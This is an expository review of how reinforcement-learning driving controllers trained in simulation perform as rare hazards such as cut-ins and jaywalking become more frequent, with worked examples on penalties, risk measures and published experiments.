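# How Reinforcement-Learning Driving Controllers Perform as Rare Hazardous Events Become More Frequent

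## Learned driving controllers and rare events

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program acts, receives a numerical score for what follows, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Engineers use it to produce driving controllers, which are learned rules, also called policies, that map what a vehicle observes to an action such as braking or changing lane. Most of this training happens in simulation, because a controller that learns from collisions must experience them during training. In a simulator, the engineer decides how often a pedestrian steps out or another car cuts in, and that frequency may not match the frequency on real roads. A controller may therefore encounter hazards far more often in use than it did in training. The effect on collisions and traffic flow depends on the mix of situations in training, the penalty for a collision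 and, to a surprising degree, how failures are counted.

### Learning to drive from rewards

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, train a controller to drive one car among others on a two-lane highway in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. At every time step the controller receives a *state*, which is a list of 29 numbers. Twenty-five of them give the position, speed and heading of the car and its four nearest neighbours, ahead and behind in each lane. The other four give the car's current lane, its target lane, its desired speed and whether it is close to the line between the lanes. The simulator supplies exact values, so the controller does not have to detect vehicles in camera images. The controller then outputs one of five *actions*: speed up, hold speed, slow down, move left or move right.

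The controller receives a *reward* after each step. Yan and colleagues set the reward to the car's speed divided by its desired speed if the car keeps a safe distance, and to zero otherwise. A distance is safe if the car could still avoid a collision when the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, and a collision ends it immediately.

Training aims to maximize the *discounted return*, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r is the reward at each step and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% as much as the same reward now. A collision lowers the return by more than the explicit penalty because the controller also loses the rewards it would have earned afterward. At a reward of 1 per step, 300 steps at the desired speed add about 95 to the return, and a crash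 at the start loses nearly all of that. If the engineer also subtracts a *safety penalty* (L) of 10 for the collision, the crash lowers the return by about 105. Doubling the penalty to 20 raises the total loss to about 115, an increase of about a tenth.

Yan and colleagues use a *value-based* method, the deep Q-network or DQN. A neural network estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards; driving then means taking the action with the highest estimate. To improve the estimates, the algorithm compares each one with a target computed a step later:

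y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over the actions available there. If the episode has ended, the target is the last reward alone. Suppose the network rates "faster" at 60 behind a braking car, and that action leads straight to a crash with a penalty of 10. The target is −10, and training pulls the estimate down towards it. The target for the preceding state includes this estimate, so that state's value also drops on a later pass, and the effect of the crash spreads back through the steps that led to it. To keep training stable, the algorithm stores past steps in a memory and trains on random samples from it, and it computes the targets with a copy of the network that changes more slowly. Hazardous steps make up no larger a share of this memory than of the driving itself, which is one reason rare events are hard to learn from.

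*Policy-gradient* methods skip the ranking of actions by estimated value. The network outputs a probability for each action, and training shifts those probabilities directly. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MindDrive*, apply the most common such method in driving research, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to a model that first selects a driving decision in words and then turns it into a path. The reward is sparse: +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision, a red-light violation or another major infraction, and 0 the rest of the time. A penalty event also ends the run, so a crash costs the −1 and the chance of the +1 as well. A second network estimates the return to expect from each state, and the difference between what followed an action and that expectation is the action's *advantage*, A. PPO then maximises, averaged over all steps,

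min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where ρ is the new probability of the action divided by the old one, and the clip function holds ρ inside the stated range. The setting ε is typically 0.1 or 0.2. If the controller used to brake in some state with probability 0.10 and braking turned out well, then with ε = 0.2 the objective gives no further credit once the probability passes 0.12. One lucky or disastrous run cannot overturn the whole controller.

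In practice, DQN needs a short list of actions to compare, and it can reuse old experience. PPO learns from runs of the current controller and also suits continuous commands, such as the steering and throttle values that *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses as actions. Both methods are "model-free", meaning they learn from experience without building a model of how traffic moves. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) examines about 100 papers that use CARLA and finds model-free methods in more than 80% of them.

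### Events, exposure and collisions

A *hazardous event* is a defined occurrence that the vehicle does not cause and must react to. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) give a detailed example of such a definition in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*. They insert a vehicle into a reconstructed street scene and script a pedestrian to walk out from behind it into the test car's path. They set the severity by the time to collision when the pedestrian first becomes visible, between 1.10 and 2.00 seconds. They calculate this time for a car approaching at a fixed nominal speed, so the script does not depend on the model under test. They pair each scene with one that has the same obstructing vehicle but no pedestrian. Their models learn from demonstrations rather than rewards, but the definition would work equally well for a reinforcement-learning controller.

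The *event probability* (p) is the chance that the event occurs per unit of exposure, which can be a time step, an episode, an encounter or a kilometre. A value of p means little without its unit. For example, if a hazard has probability 0.001 per time step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one event in a 300-step episode is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. The same traffic can therefore be reported as 0.1% per time step or 26% per episode.

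| Event probability per step | Expected events in 300 steps | Chance of at least one event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 0.001 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 95% |

The per-episode figure in the last column also barely changes above 0.01 per step, because almost every episode then contains at least one event. The number of events the controller has to survive still rises in proportion to the per-step rate.

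A cautious controller can look poor in a simulator that draws hazards per time step and good in one that draws them per kilometre, even if it drives the same way in both. At ten steps per second, a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 900 metres in 300 steps, and a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 450. If the simulator draws hazards per step, the slower car meets twice as many per kilometre. If it draws them per kilometre, both cars meet the same number on a given trip, and the slower one has more time to respond to each.

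On real roads, how often a fleet meets rare events also depends on its number of vehicles. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, describes handling "one in a million" events every week in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). If that means one event per million miles, a fleet that drives millions of miles a week would be expected to meet them that often. Public figures are seldom detailed enough to estimate p for a given hazard. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of safety evidence for European regulators, reports collision rates for the company's driver-assistance system by class of road, but acknowledges that the fleet-wide figures do not control for traffic density, weather, or how often the car faces situations such as merges in heavy traffic. A low rate per mile could therefore result from handling hard situations well or from meeting few of them.

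Two more quantities distinguish those explanations. The *conditional collision probability* (c) is the chance of a collision once the event has occurred. The *collision rate* is the number of collisions per unit of exposure, with or without an event, so it depends on p, on c, and on the crashes that happen in ordinary traffic. A controller that hits 2 of every 100 pedestrians who step out has c = 0.02, however often pedestrians step out.

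A controller can have a low c and still drive badly, as Luo and colleagues found. Five rounds of extra training raised one model's collision-free rate from 0.390 to 0.765 around the moment the pedestrian emerged, measured on the paths the model planned. That corresponds to a drop in c from about 0.61 to 0.24. When they trained without the matching pedestrian-free scenarios, the rate reached 0.944, but the model had learned to brake indiscriminately.

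Safety figures should therefore be reported with a measure of how much caution slows traffic. The natural choice is *throughput*, the number of vehicles or trips completed per unit of time. Many studies give only the test car's mean speed or travel time, which is a weaker measure because a car that forces its way into a gap saves time itself but makes the drivers behind it brake. Delavari and colleagues list success rate, collision rate, lane deviation and a composite driving score as the most common metrics in CARLA research. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that composite scores can hide trade-offs between safety and progress. A change in event frequency is likely to shift the balance between the two.

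### More events, more training, or a new event

Suppose an engineer trains the highway controller with one forced cut-in per 10,000 steps, then finds that the real road has one per 1,000. The question "How will it cope with more cut-ins?" can mean several things, and published results often don't distinguish between them.

If the engineer leaves the controller unchanged, its response to any given state stays the same, and collisions rise because hazardous events happen more often. Testing one trained controller at several event probabilities is called a *fixed-policy sweep*. For well-separated events, c should stay constant across the sweep. But at ten times the frequency, some cut-ins arrive in quick succession, and the second may come before the car has rebuilt its gap from the first, which could raise c.

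The engineer might instead train a new controller at one cut-in per 1,000 steps and test it at that same rate. Repeating this for each event probability gives a *retrained sweep*. Each point comes from a different controller, so the results describe a training procedure. More cut-ins during training reduce the reward for driving fast and increase the reward for keeping a distance, so the new controller may keep a larger gap even when nobody is cutting in. Collisions per event and throughput could therefore both fall as events become more common.

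The frequency of hazardous events can also differ between training and testing. Fu and colleagues collect experience on routes that the model failed to complete after an earlier stage of training, and Luo and colleagues generate more new scenes at the severity levels where their model fails most. Both methods deliberately make difficult situations more common in training, regardless of how often they occur in real driving.

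If nothing like a mattress sliding off a truck occurred in training, the event's probability there was zero, and no amount of data on cut-ins can be used to predict how the controller will respond. This was the case for the starting figure of 0.390 in the pedestrian experiment, because the existing driving data contained no events of the kind it tested. Huang and colleagues test for unfamiliarity more broadly by moving their controller to unseen towns and traffic densities. In every new town, its collisions were the least severe of all the methods they compared. These results are useful evidence about generalisation but provide little evidence about event frequency, because a new town also changes the road layout, and denser traffic brings more cut-ins, tighter gaps and unfamiliar configurations at once.

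### Where driving uses reinforcement learning today

Much of the research still uses small controllers in simulators, like the highway example, as do most of the experiments that deliberately vary event frequency. Larger driving models are usually first trained to imitate recorded human driving, and reinforcement learning is one of several ways to refine them afterwards. Yang and colleagues, who survey this refinement stage, describe the area as early-stage and find that tests on real vehicles are scarce and hard to compare because their vehicles, sensors, scenarios and metrics differ.

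NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) follows the two-stage pattern and has driven on city streets. In simulation, it left the road 35% less often than a baseline that only predicts paths and had 25% fewer close encounters. Those results are for the whole system, while the gains NVIDIA credits to reinforcement learning itself are in the quality of the model's written reasoning and how well that reasoning matches the model's actions.

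Other groups give rewards a larger role. *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) uses PPO to train a "teacher" inside interactive worlds built from driving logs, then trains a camera-only planner to copy the teacher, with no human trajectories as targets. *Announcing OpenGigaflow* (Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues) describes controllers trained without recorded driving. They learn by driving among copies of themselves on simulated maps, at 10.5 million vehicle-steps a second on eight graphics processors. At that speed, an event with a probability of one in a million per step occurs about ten times a second, though it still makes up only one in a million training steps.

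Companies with cars on the road confirm that they use reinforcement learning but say little about how much. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a training loop in simulation that rewards and penalises the driving model, and a separate onboard layer that checks each path the model proposes. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, wrote that the post revealed "a little more" of the company's approach. That description is fair, since the post does not quantify what reinforcement learning contributes.

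Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions* reproduces in full Tesla's release notes for version 14.3 of its driver-assistance software. The notes list an upgraded reinforcement-learning stage, with training on harder examples and added rewards for proactive safety around small animals. Yet Tesla describes the core network on its European dashboard as one that learns to imitate good human driving. The two descriptions can both be accurate if imitation comes before reinforcement learning, but neither shows how much each stage contributes.

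Even the more open releases are incomplete. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) points out that NVIDIA published the weights of its Alpamayo model but not the training recipe or the 80,000 hours of driving data behind it. Without the recipe, outsiders cannot determine how often a given hazard occurred in training, so they cannot tell whether it is more or less frequent on the road.

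## What theory predicts as event probability rises

An engineer can work out how a controller's results would change with a hazard's frequency without knowing how often the hazard occurs on the road. In a made-up example with invented numbers, a car has to pass a parked van, and on a share p of passages a pedestrian steps out from behind it. Passing fast takes 10 seconds, and the car hits 40% of the pedestrians who step out (c = 0.4). Passing slowly takes 16 seconds, and the car hits 2% of them (c = 0.02). Each collision adds a safety penalty L of 1,000 seconds, which puts delay and danger on one scale. A realistic L would have to be far higher, but a small value keeps the arithmetic readable.

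### One controller, one straight line

Let J₀ be the average of some quantity over passages without the event, and J₁ its average over passages with the event. Across all passages, the average is

J(p) = (1 − p) J₀ + p J₁

which is a straight line in p. The quantity can be collisions, seconds, hard stops or the discounted return. The formula requires that the controller stays the same, that the event happens at most once per passage, and that its chance does not depend on how the car drives. A change in p then changes only the weights of the two groups. The controller does not have to drive well, or see everything around it, for this to hold.

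For fast passing, J₀ is 10 seconds and J₁ is 10 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 410 seconds, so the average cost is 10 + 400p. For slow passing, the average cost is 16 + 20p.

Two points determine a line, so the engineer can test at two convenient probabilities and calculate the rest. In a simulation with p = 0.0001, 9,999 of every 10,000 passages would have no pedestrian. It is quicker to run some passages with no pedestrian and some with a pedestrian every time, which gives J₀ and J₁ directly. By the formula, the fast car's average cost at p = 0.0001 is then 10.04 seconds. A test at an intermediate probability is still a useful check. If the result is further from the line than chance would explain, given the number of runs, one of the conditions has failed.

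### What bends the line

Most test episodes include more than one passage. On a trip past 20 vans, the chance of at least one collision is 1 − (1 − cp)²⁰. For the fast car, this is 7.7% at p = 0.01 and 56% at p = 0.1, whereas a proportional rise would give 77%. The curve flattens because each trip counts as at most one failure. If the car drives until its first crash, it completes 1/(cp) passages on average, which is 250 at p = 0.01 and 25 at p = 0.1.

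That last formula is an instance of a general result about systems that move between states at random. *Parametric Markov Chains* (2017) covers the case in which the transition probabilities depend on parameters such as p. The chance of ever reaching a given state, such as a crash, is then a rational function of the parameters (one polynomial divided by another), and so are expected costs. *Analyzing Value Functions of States in Parametric Markov Chains* (2025) works with the same functions. If the function is more complicated than a straight line, determining it takes more than two test points.

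Events can also interact. Suppose two vans stand close together, and a slow car that has just braked for one pedestrian hits the next with probability 0.2 instead of 0.02. Ignoring the few trips that end at the first van, the expected number of collisions is 0.04p + 0.18p². The squared term adds less than 5% at p = 0.01 but more than triples the total at p = 0.5. A test in which pedestrians almost never step out would not reveal this interaction.

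Throughput is nonlinear in p for a different reason. It is inversely proportional to the average time per car. If cars pass the van one at a time and each collision blocks the lane for 1,000 seconds, the fast controller lets through 3,600/(10 + 400p) cars an hour. That is 360 at p = 0 and 72 at p = 0.1. At p = 0.05 it is 120, but a straight line between those two values would give 216. Interpolating the average time, which is linear in p, and then calculating throughput from it avoids this error.

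A controller with memory can break the rule without being retrained. For example, a controller might pass slowly if a pedestrian has stepped out on any of its last 50 passages, and fast otherwise. At p = 0.02 it would have about 32 collisions per 10,000 passages. At p = 0.1 it would have about 22, because it would drive slowly nearly all the time.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that such memory can be valuable, using an example in which one of two actions always leads to a reward and the other never does, but the decision-maker does not know which. Without memory, the decision-maker can do no better than pick at random and collect half of the available reward. With memory, the decision-maker learns from the first attempt which action works and collects every reward from then on.

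### Why more hazards can mean fewer collisions

In a retrained sweep, if training finds the best option every time, the controller passes fast while 10 + 400p is below 16 + 20p. The two costs are equal at the crossover probability

p* = extra time / (reduction in c × L) = 6 / (0.38 × 1,000) ≈ 0.016

With L = 100, the crossover is at about 0.16. The choice depends only on the product of p and L, so doubling the penalty has the same effect on the car's driving as doubling the number of pedestrians. An engineer could instead cap the collision probability, but Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) object in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* that a cap on expected cost averages a momentary danger over the whole trip.

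| Event probability | Average cost, fast | Average cost, slow | Better option | Its collisions per 10,000 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10.4 s | 16.0 s | fast | 4 |
| 0.015 | 16.0 s | 16.3 s | fast | 60 |
| 0.02 | 18.0 s | 16.4 s | slow | 4 |
| 0.1 | 50.0 s | 18.0 s | slow | 20 |
| 0.4 | 170.0 s | 24.0 s | slow | 80 |

At the crossover, the retrained controller's collision rate falls from about 0.0063 to 0.0003 per passage, but its travel time rises from 10 to 16 seconds. The collision rate is the same at p = 0.02 as at p = 0.001, even though pedestrians step out 20 times as often. It does not return to its earlier peak until p reaches about 0.32.

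*Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in the Presence of Uncertainty* (Rezaee, Yadmellat and Chamorro, 2021) describes a similar switch on a small grid, where an agent walks to a goal near a cliff. Each step carries a penalty of 1 and a fall a penalty of 20, and with probability p a random downward move replaces the agent's own. The short path along the edge has the best average reward at p = 0.01, but the longer path does at p = 0.1. With more options there are more such switches. *SEA-PARAM* (2017) treats the performance of each possible controller as a curve over the parameter, so the best result from retraining at any p is the value of the best curve at that point.

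The size of the drop in collisions depends on the car having only two speeds. Suppose instead that the car can choose any passing time T from 10 seconds upwards, and that c = 0.4 e^(−(T − 10)/2), a curve that runs through both original points. Minimising T + pLc then gives c = 2/(pL) for every p above 0.005. In that range, the collision rate pc stays at 2/L, or 0.002, as pedestrians become more common, and each tenfold increase in p adds 4.6 seconds to the passing time.

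More generally, the collision rate of the best controller is 1/(Lh), where h is the proportional fall in c from one more second of caution. This rate rises with p if h shrinks as the car slows down, and falls if h grows. Collision rates therefore have no general trend when the controller is retrained at each value of p, and an experiment that finds fewer collisions at higher p does not contradict one that finds more.

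### Training at one rate and driving at another

When a controller is trained at one event probability and used at another, the *mismatch loss* is the difference between its expected cost and the lowest achievable cost at the new probability. In the two-speed example, the loss is zero if both probabilities lie on the same side of the crossover, and 380 × |p − 0.0158| seconds otherwise, where p is the probability in use. Training at 0.001 produces a fast controller. At p = 0.05, its expected cost is 30 seconds per passage, compared with 17 for the slow controller, so the loss is 13 seconds. For a controller trained at 0.05 and used at 0.001, the loss is 5.6 seconds.

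The loss from excessive caution is at most the 6 seconds of extra travel time, while the loss from insufficient caution grows with p and would reach 374 seconds if a pedestrian stepped out every time. When the true rate is uncertain, this asymmetry favors training with too many hazards rather than too few, provided that L reflects the real harm of a collision.

Varshney and Varshney (2008), in *Quantization of Prior Probabilities for Hypothesis Testing*, proved the general pattern for decisions between two possibilities on noisy evidence. One of their examples is a referee who must judge whether a player committed a foul and knows that some players foul more often than others. If the referee uses a rule tuned to one foul rate, the expected loss is a straight line in the true rate. The lowest possible expected loss is a curve that bends downwards and touches the line only at the rate for which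 the rule was tuned. Near that point, the gap grows with the square of the error in the assumed rate, so small errors add little loss.

The driving example behaves the same way when the controller can choose its speed freely. Its mismatch loss is 2(r − 1 − ln r) seconds, where r is the event rate in use divided by the rate in training (both above 0.005). A 10% difference between the two rates gives a loss of 0.01 seconds. The loss is 0.6 seconds if events are twice as common as in training, 13.4 seconds if they are ten times as common, and 2.8 seconds if they are a tenth as common.

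### Preparing for the worst rate in a range

An engineer who knows only that p lies somewhere in a range can choose the controller with the lowest cost at its worst p in that range. Grand-Clément shows in small examples why this can be easy. If the return is a linear function of p, or a ratio of two linear functions, the worst p is at one end of the range. In the van example, both costs rise with p, so the worst p is always the upper end, and the robust controller is the best one for that end. For a range from 0.0001 to 0.05, that controller passes slowly.

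The task becomes much harder when many uncertain probabilities depend on each other. Grand-Clément also proves that even finding the worst case for one fixed controller can be NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

If the true p is 0.0001, the robust controller adds almost 6 seconds to every passage, a 60% increase in travel time. Over a million passages, it prevents 38 collisions and adds about 1,670 hours of travel, or 44 hours per collision prevented. Many people would accept that delay to avoid hitting a pedestrian. An engineer who accepts it values avoiding a collision at more than 158,000 seconds, so L = 1,000 was too low from the start. With the higher penalty, ordinary average-cost training would also produce a controller that passes slowly.

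Rezaee and colleagues go further and ignore probabilities. Their controllers estimate a range of possible returns for each action and choose the action whose lowest estimate is best. They tested them in the traffic simulator SUMO, at a pedestrian crossing with a blocked view. Compared with the same algorithm trained on average reward, the cautious version reduced collisions from 17.2% to 6.4% and mean speed from 9.25 to 7.03 metres per second.

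On a curved road with a stationary vehicle in half of the episodes, collisions fell from 37.6% to 3.7% and speed from 9.90 to 4.15 metres per second. A hand-written planner that always assumed a hidden obstacle had no collisions on that road at 7.26 metres per second, so much of the slowdown was not needed to avoid collisions. Hazards were common in these tests, but an exact worst-case controller would have driven just as slowly if the stationary vehicle had appeared once in 10,000 episodes.

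Some training methods create the worst case with an *adversary*, a second program that learns to cause trouble for the driver. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* that existing designs do not reflect how rare real dangers are and do not make the driver robust enough for practical use. Their adversary concentrates on causing failures such as collisions, while the driver learns to balance safety and efficiency from both ordinary and adversarial experience.

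### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average outcome over the worst fraction α of cases. When α = 1, it is the ordinary average, and as α approaches zero, it approaches the worst possible outcome.

In the van example, CVaR is the average over the worst 1% of passages. As long as fewer than 1% of passages end in a collision, that group contains all of the collisions and some uneventful passages, so each collision weighs 100 times as much as in the ordinary average. The fast controller's CVaR is 10 + 40,000p seconds and the slow one's is 16 + 2,000p seconds. The two are equal at p = 6/38,000, or about 0.00016, which is a hundredth of the crossover under the ordinary average.

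Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proved that, in general, the CVaR of a total cost equals its expected value after an adversary has changed the transition probabilities as harmfully as possible without making any complete sequence of events more than 1/α times as likely. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) contains a small example with α = 0.1, in which the adversary raises the probability of a bad transition from 0.1 to 1. Because the limit applies to the whole trip, the adversary cannot raise probabilities by the full factor of 1/α again at every step. A controller that applied the same α separately at each step would be far more cautious.

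If events stay rare, CVaR loses almost as much time as the worst-case approach over part of the range. At p = 0.001, the car passes slowly and loses 5.6 seconds per passage compared with the best average. Below p = 0.00016, the car drives fast again under CVaR, while a controller prepared for p = 0.05 would stay slow.

How much caution adds to time or cost also depends on the alternatives available. Chow and colleagues planned routes across a grid with 80 obstacles, then randomly moved about half of the obstacles by one cell and ran each plan 400 times. The plan that minimised average cost failed more than 120 times. A CVaR plan with α = 0.11 failed 5 times, and the cost of its successful runs was only 4% higher (18.9 against 18.1). That map had a slightly longer route with much more clearance. No such option exists beside the van, where caution takes 60% more time.

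CVaR also becomes insensitive to further collisions once events are common enough for collisions to fill the worst 1% of passages. In the example, the fast controller reaches that point at p = 0.025 and the slow one at p = 0.5. Above p = 0.497, the fast controller has the better CVaR despite having 20 times as many collisions, because its crashes take 6 seconds less.

The same effect can stop a controller from learning. A common training method runs a batch of trips, keeps the worst share α and adjusts the controller to improve those. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, point out that the adjustment is zero if all the trips it keeps are equally bad. Suppose the fast car trains at p = 0.1, where it crashes on 4% of passages. With α = 1%, the method keeps only identical crashes and discards any passage on which the car happened to drive slowly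 and succeeded. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this "blindness to success" and proves that the chance of escaping it shrinks exponentially as the share of equally bad outcomes grows beyond α.

Several methods use the data that would otherwise be discarded. *Return Capping* (2025) trains on every trip but caps returns at a threshold, so a very good trip counts no more than an adequate one. Luo and Delage add a second training term that uses all trips.

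### Where the assumptions break down

The predictions for retrained controllers assume that the controller can match its driving to p. In reality p differs from street to street, and the controller may not be able to tell which streets are dangerous. Suppose half of all passages have p = 0.001 and half have p = 0.05. A controller that recognises the dangerous streets passes slowly on them and fast on the others, with an average loss of 13.7 seconds. One that cannot recognise them faces an average p of 0.0255 and passes slowly everywhere, with an average loss of 16.5 seconds. To predict behaviour, an engineer therefore needs to know how the events are distributed and what the car can observe about them, as well as their average probability.

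Sorting risks into rough categories recovers much of this loss. Varshney and Varshney studied decision-makers who can distinguish only a limited number of risk levels. The best boundary between two categories is the risk level at which both give the same loss. When there are many categories, doubling their number cuts the remaining loss to roughly a quarter. *Optimal Grouping for Group Minimax Hypothesis Testing* (2013) describes how to choose the groups to limit the largest loss instead of the average loss.

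The theory also assumes that training finds the best controller. At p = 0.0001, however, a run of 10,000 passages has a 37% chance of containing no pedestrian to learn from. CVaR does not solve this, because the worst 1% of recorded outcomes cannot include an event that never occurred. In *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019) used an adversary because random disturbances are very unlikely to produce catastrophes. The driver could not earn any reward when the adversary was active from the start, so they let the driver learn basic skills before introducing the adversary.

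Imperfect learning can reverse the predicted ranking. A controller that maximises average reward should, by definition, earn at least as much on average as a cautious one. But Rezaee and colleagues found that the average-reward controller earned 76 per episode at the pedestrian crossing, while the cautious one earned 103. They attribute the gap mainly to penalties for hard braking. A perfect learner would have accounted for those penalties, although some of the gap could come from training on discounted rewards. A planner that drove at the speed limit regardless of obstacles earned 114.

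In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) saw a similar reversal with a simulated off-road car. Training on roughly the worst 10% of outcomes made the car faster than training on the average, with far fewer rollovers. They attribute this to rare crashes distorting the average-reward learner's estimates. Performance dropped sharply when they trained on only the worst 5% or less, so the 1% level in the van example could be hard to use in practice.

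Finally, other road users react to the car. A driver is more likely to cut in ahead of a car that leaves a large gap, and a pedestrian may step out in front of a slow car but wait for a fast one. The event probability then depends on the controller, so a tester cannot set one value for both controllers. If slow passing made pedestrians step out twice as often, the crossover in the example would rise only from 0.0158 to 0.0167. If they stepped out ten times as often, it would rise to 0.03. If they stepped out 20 times as often, slow passing would cause as many collisions as fast passing and still take 6 seconds longer.

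## Experiments that change the traffic a trained controller meets

Few recent studies vary the probability of hazardous events while keeping the trained controller fixed, though this takes little extra work in a simulator. Most instead change the number of vehicles, the aggression of other drivers or the road layout, which are imperfect substitutes for that probability.

### A direct sweep of jaywalking

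Aryan, Raghupathruni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty*, vary the probability that pedestrians jaywalk. Their simulated district measures 120 by 120 metres and has two junctions, six crosswalks and 12 pedestrians. A single car drives through it in episodes of up to 50 seconds, at no more than 30 km/h. When pedestrians decide to cross, they jaywalk with probability 0.25 × τ, where τ is a personality trait between 0 and 1 that the car cannot observe. Otherwise they use a crosswalk. On average, about 13% of crossings are jaywalking.

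The car and the pedestrians learn together, using a multi-agent version of PPO. The pedestrians learn only when to go and when to wait, while fixed rules control how they walk. The car reached its goal in 78% of 500 test episodes and hit a pedestrian in 14%. The simulator counts a hit whenever the car's centre comes within 1.5 metres of a pedestrian's centre.

Jaywalking made up 13% of crossings but accounted for 62% of collisions. Dividing each group's share of collisions by its share of crossings gives the relative risk per crossing:

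(0.62 / 0.13) / (0.38 / 0.87) ≈ 11

The car's speed may explain why a jaywalking crossing was 11 times as dangerous as a crosswalk crossing. Within 3 metres of a jaywalker, the car averaged 8.08 metres per second, just below its top speed of 8.33. Near crosswalk users, it averaged 5.43. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so it is more than twice as long at the higher speed.

Suppose jaywalking became twice as common, at 26% of crossings, and both risks per crossing stayed the same. Collisions per crossing would then change by a factor of

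2 × 0.62 + (0.74 / 0.87) × 0.38 ≈ 1.56

which is an increase of 56%. This is the straight-line rule from the theory, applied to two kinds of crossing.

Aryan and colleagues also ran the sweep, by scaling the 0.25 in the jaywalking formula. They do not say that they kept the same trained car throughout, but they describe the results as the limits of its learned behaviour, which suggests that the policy was fixed. The last column of the table below is a calculation from the two constant risks. It starts from the 16% observed at the default setting and allows for episodes ending at the first collision.

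| Jaywalking share of crossings | Reached goal | Collided | Collisions if both risks were constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77% | 15% | 7% |
| 5% | 77% | 15% | 11% |
| 13% | 76% | 16% | 16% |
| 30% | 73% | 18% | 26% |
| 50% | 64% | 28% | 36% |

The observed curve is much flatter than the predicted one. Removing jaywalking should have prevented more than half of the collisions, but it prevented about one in 16. A collision rate measured over 500 episodes typically varies by about 1.6 percentage points by chance, so chance cannot explain the difference between the predicted 7% and the observed 15%.

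Crosswalks may have become more dangerous once everyone used them, or the two tests may have used different pedestrians. At the default setting, the sweep gave 76% goals and 16% collisions, which matches the result for scripted pedestrians who never wait, not the 78% and 14% for pedestrians who learned to wait. If the sweep used scripted pedestrians, more people would have walked out in front of the car at crosswalks than in the test behind the 62% figure. A breakdown of collisions by type at the other settings would help to decide between these explanations, but Aryan and colleagues do not give one. Either way, the risk ratio of 11 describes who was hit at one jaywalking rate and was a poor guide to what happened at other rates.

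The curve also bends upwards. The collision rate rose by 3 percentage points between 0% and 30% jaywalking, then by 10 points between 30% and 50%. Continuing the earlier slope would give 20% at the last setting. The observed 28% is a little over two standard errors higher, so the bend is probably real. Counting at most one collision per episode would on its own flatten the curve, so an upward bend suggests that each crossing became more dangerous. For example, a car that steers around one jaywalker may have no room left to avoid the next.

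Pedestrian behaviour also affects the collision rate. Aryan and colleagues trained another car alone among scripted pedestrians. It collided in 20% of episodes with those pedestrians, but the same car collided in 16% with pedestrians who had learned to wait for fast cars. An experiment that varies hazard frequency therefore has to keep the behaviour of other road users fixed.

### Forced lane changes and the number of events in a test

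In Yan and colleagues' adversarial highway tests, a car in the neighbouring lane may force its way into the test car's lane once the two are close. The probability is 1/9 for aggressive drivers, 0 for normal drivers and, oddly, 1/27 for cautious ones. Each car gets at most one chance to do this per episode. If the three styles are equally common, as in their other tests, the average probability is 4/81, or about 4.9%, for each car that comes within range.

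They compared traffic with and without forced lane changes but did not sweep this probability. They report separate training results for each, so they probably retrained the controllers. If so, the comparison is a retrained sweep with only two points.

| Controller on a two-lane highway | Collision-free episodes, ordinary traffic | Collision-free episodes, forced lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 8.6% | 5.0% |
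| DQN with a self-adjusting safety penalty | 96.9% | 37.9% |
| DQN with a safety check on each action | 100% | 38.0% |
| The same check with refined lane rules | 100% | 87.5% |
| DQN with a rule-based driver that takes over | 89.1% | 78.1% |
| Yan and colleagues' full method | 100% | 92.9% |

Three controllers had perfect records in ordinary traffic, but their results with forced lane changes ranged from 38.0% to 92.9%. Ordinary traffic contained too few difficult situations to tell them apart.

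The full method combines up to 11 Q-networks. If the first network chooses an action that breaks the safe-distance rule, the method tries networks with fewer available actions until one chooses an action the rule allows. These fallback networks contributed more to safety than the reward rules did. Removing them lowered the collision-free share in adversarial traffic from 92.9% to 38.8%, while removing the reward rules lowered it only to 87.1%.

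The safe-distance rule depends on the positions of nearby cars, so it works at any traffic density. A forced lane change can defeat it by making a safe gap unsafe before the car has time to widen it. On a highway with more lanes, forced lane changes raised the full method's collision rate from 0% to 13.4% and reduced its average speed by 9%, from 7.34 to 6.69 metres per second.

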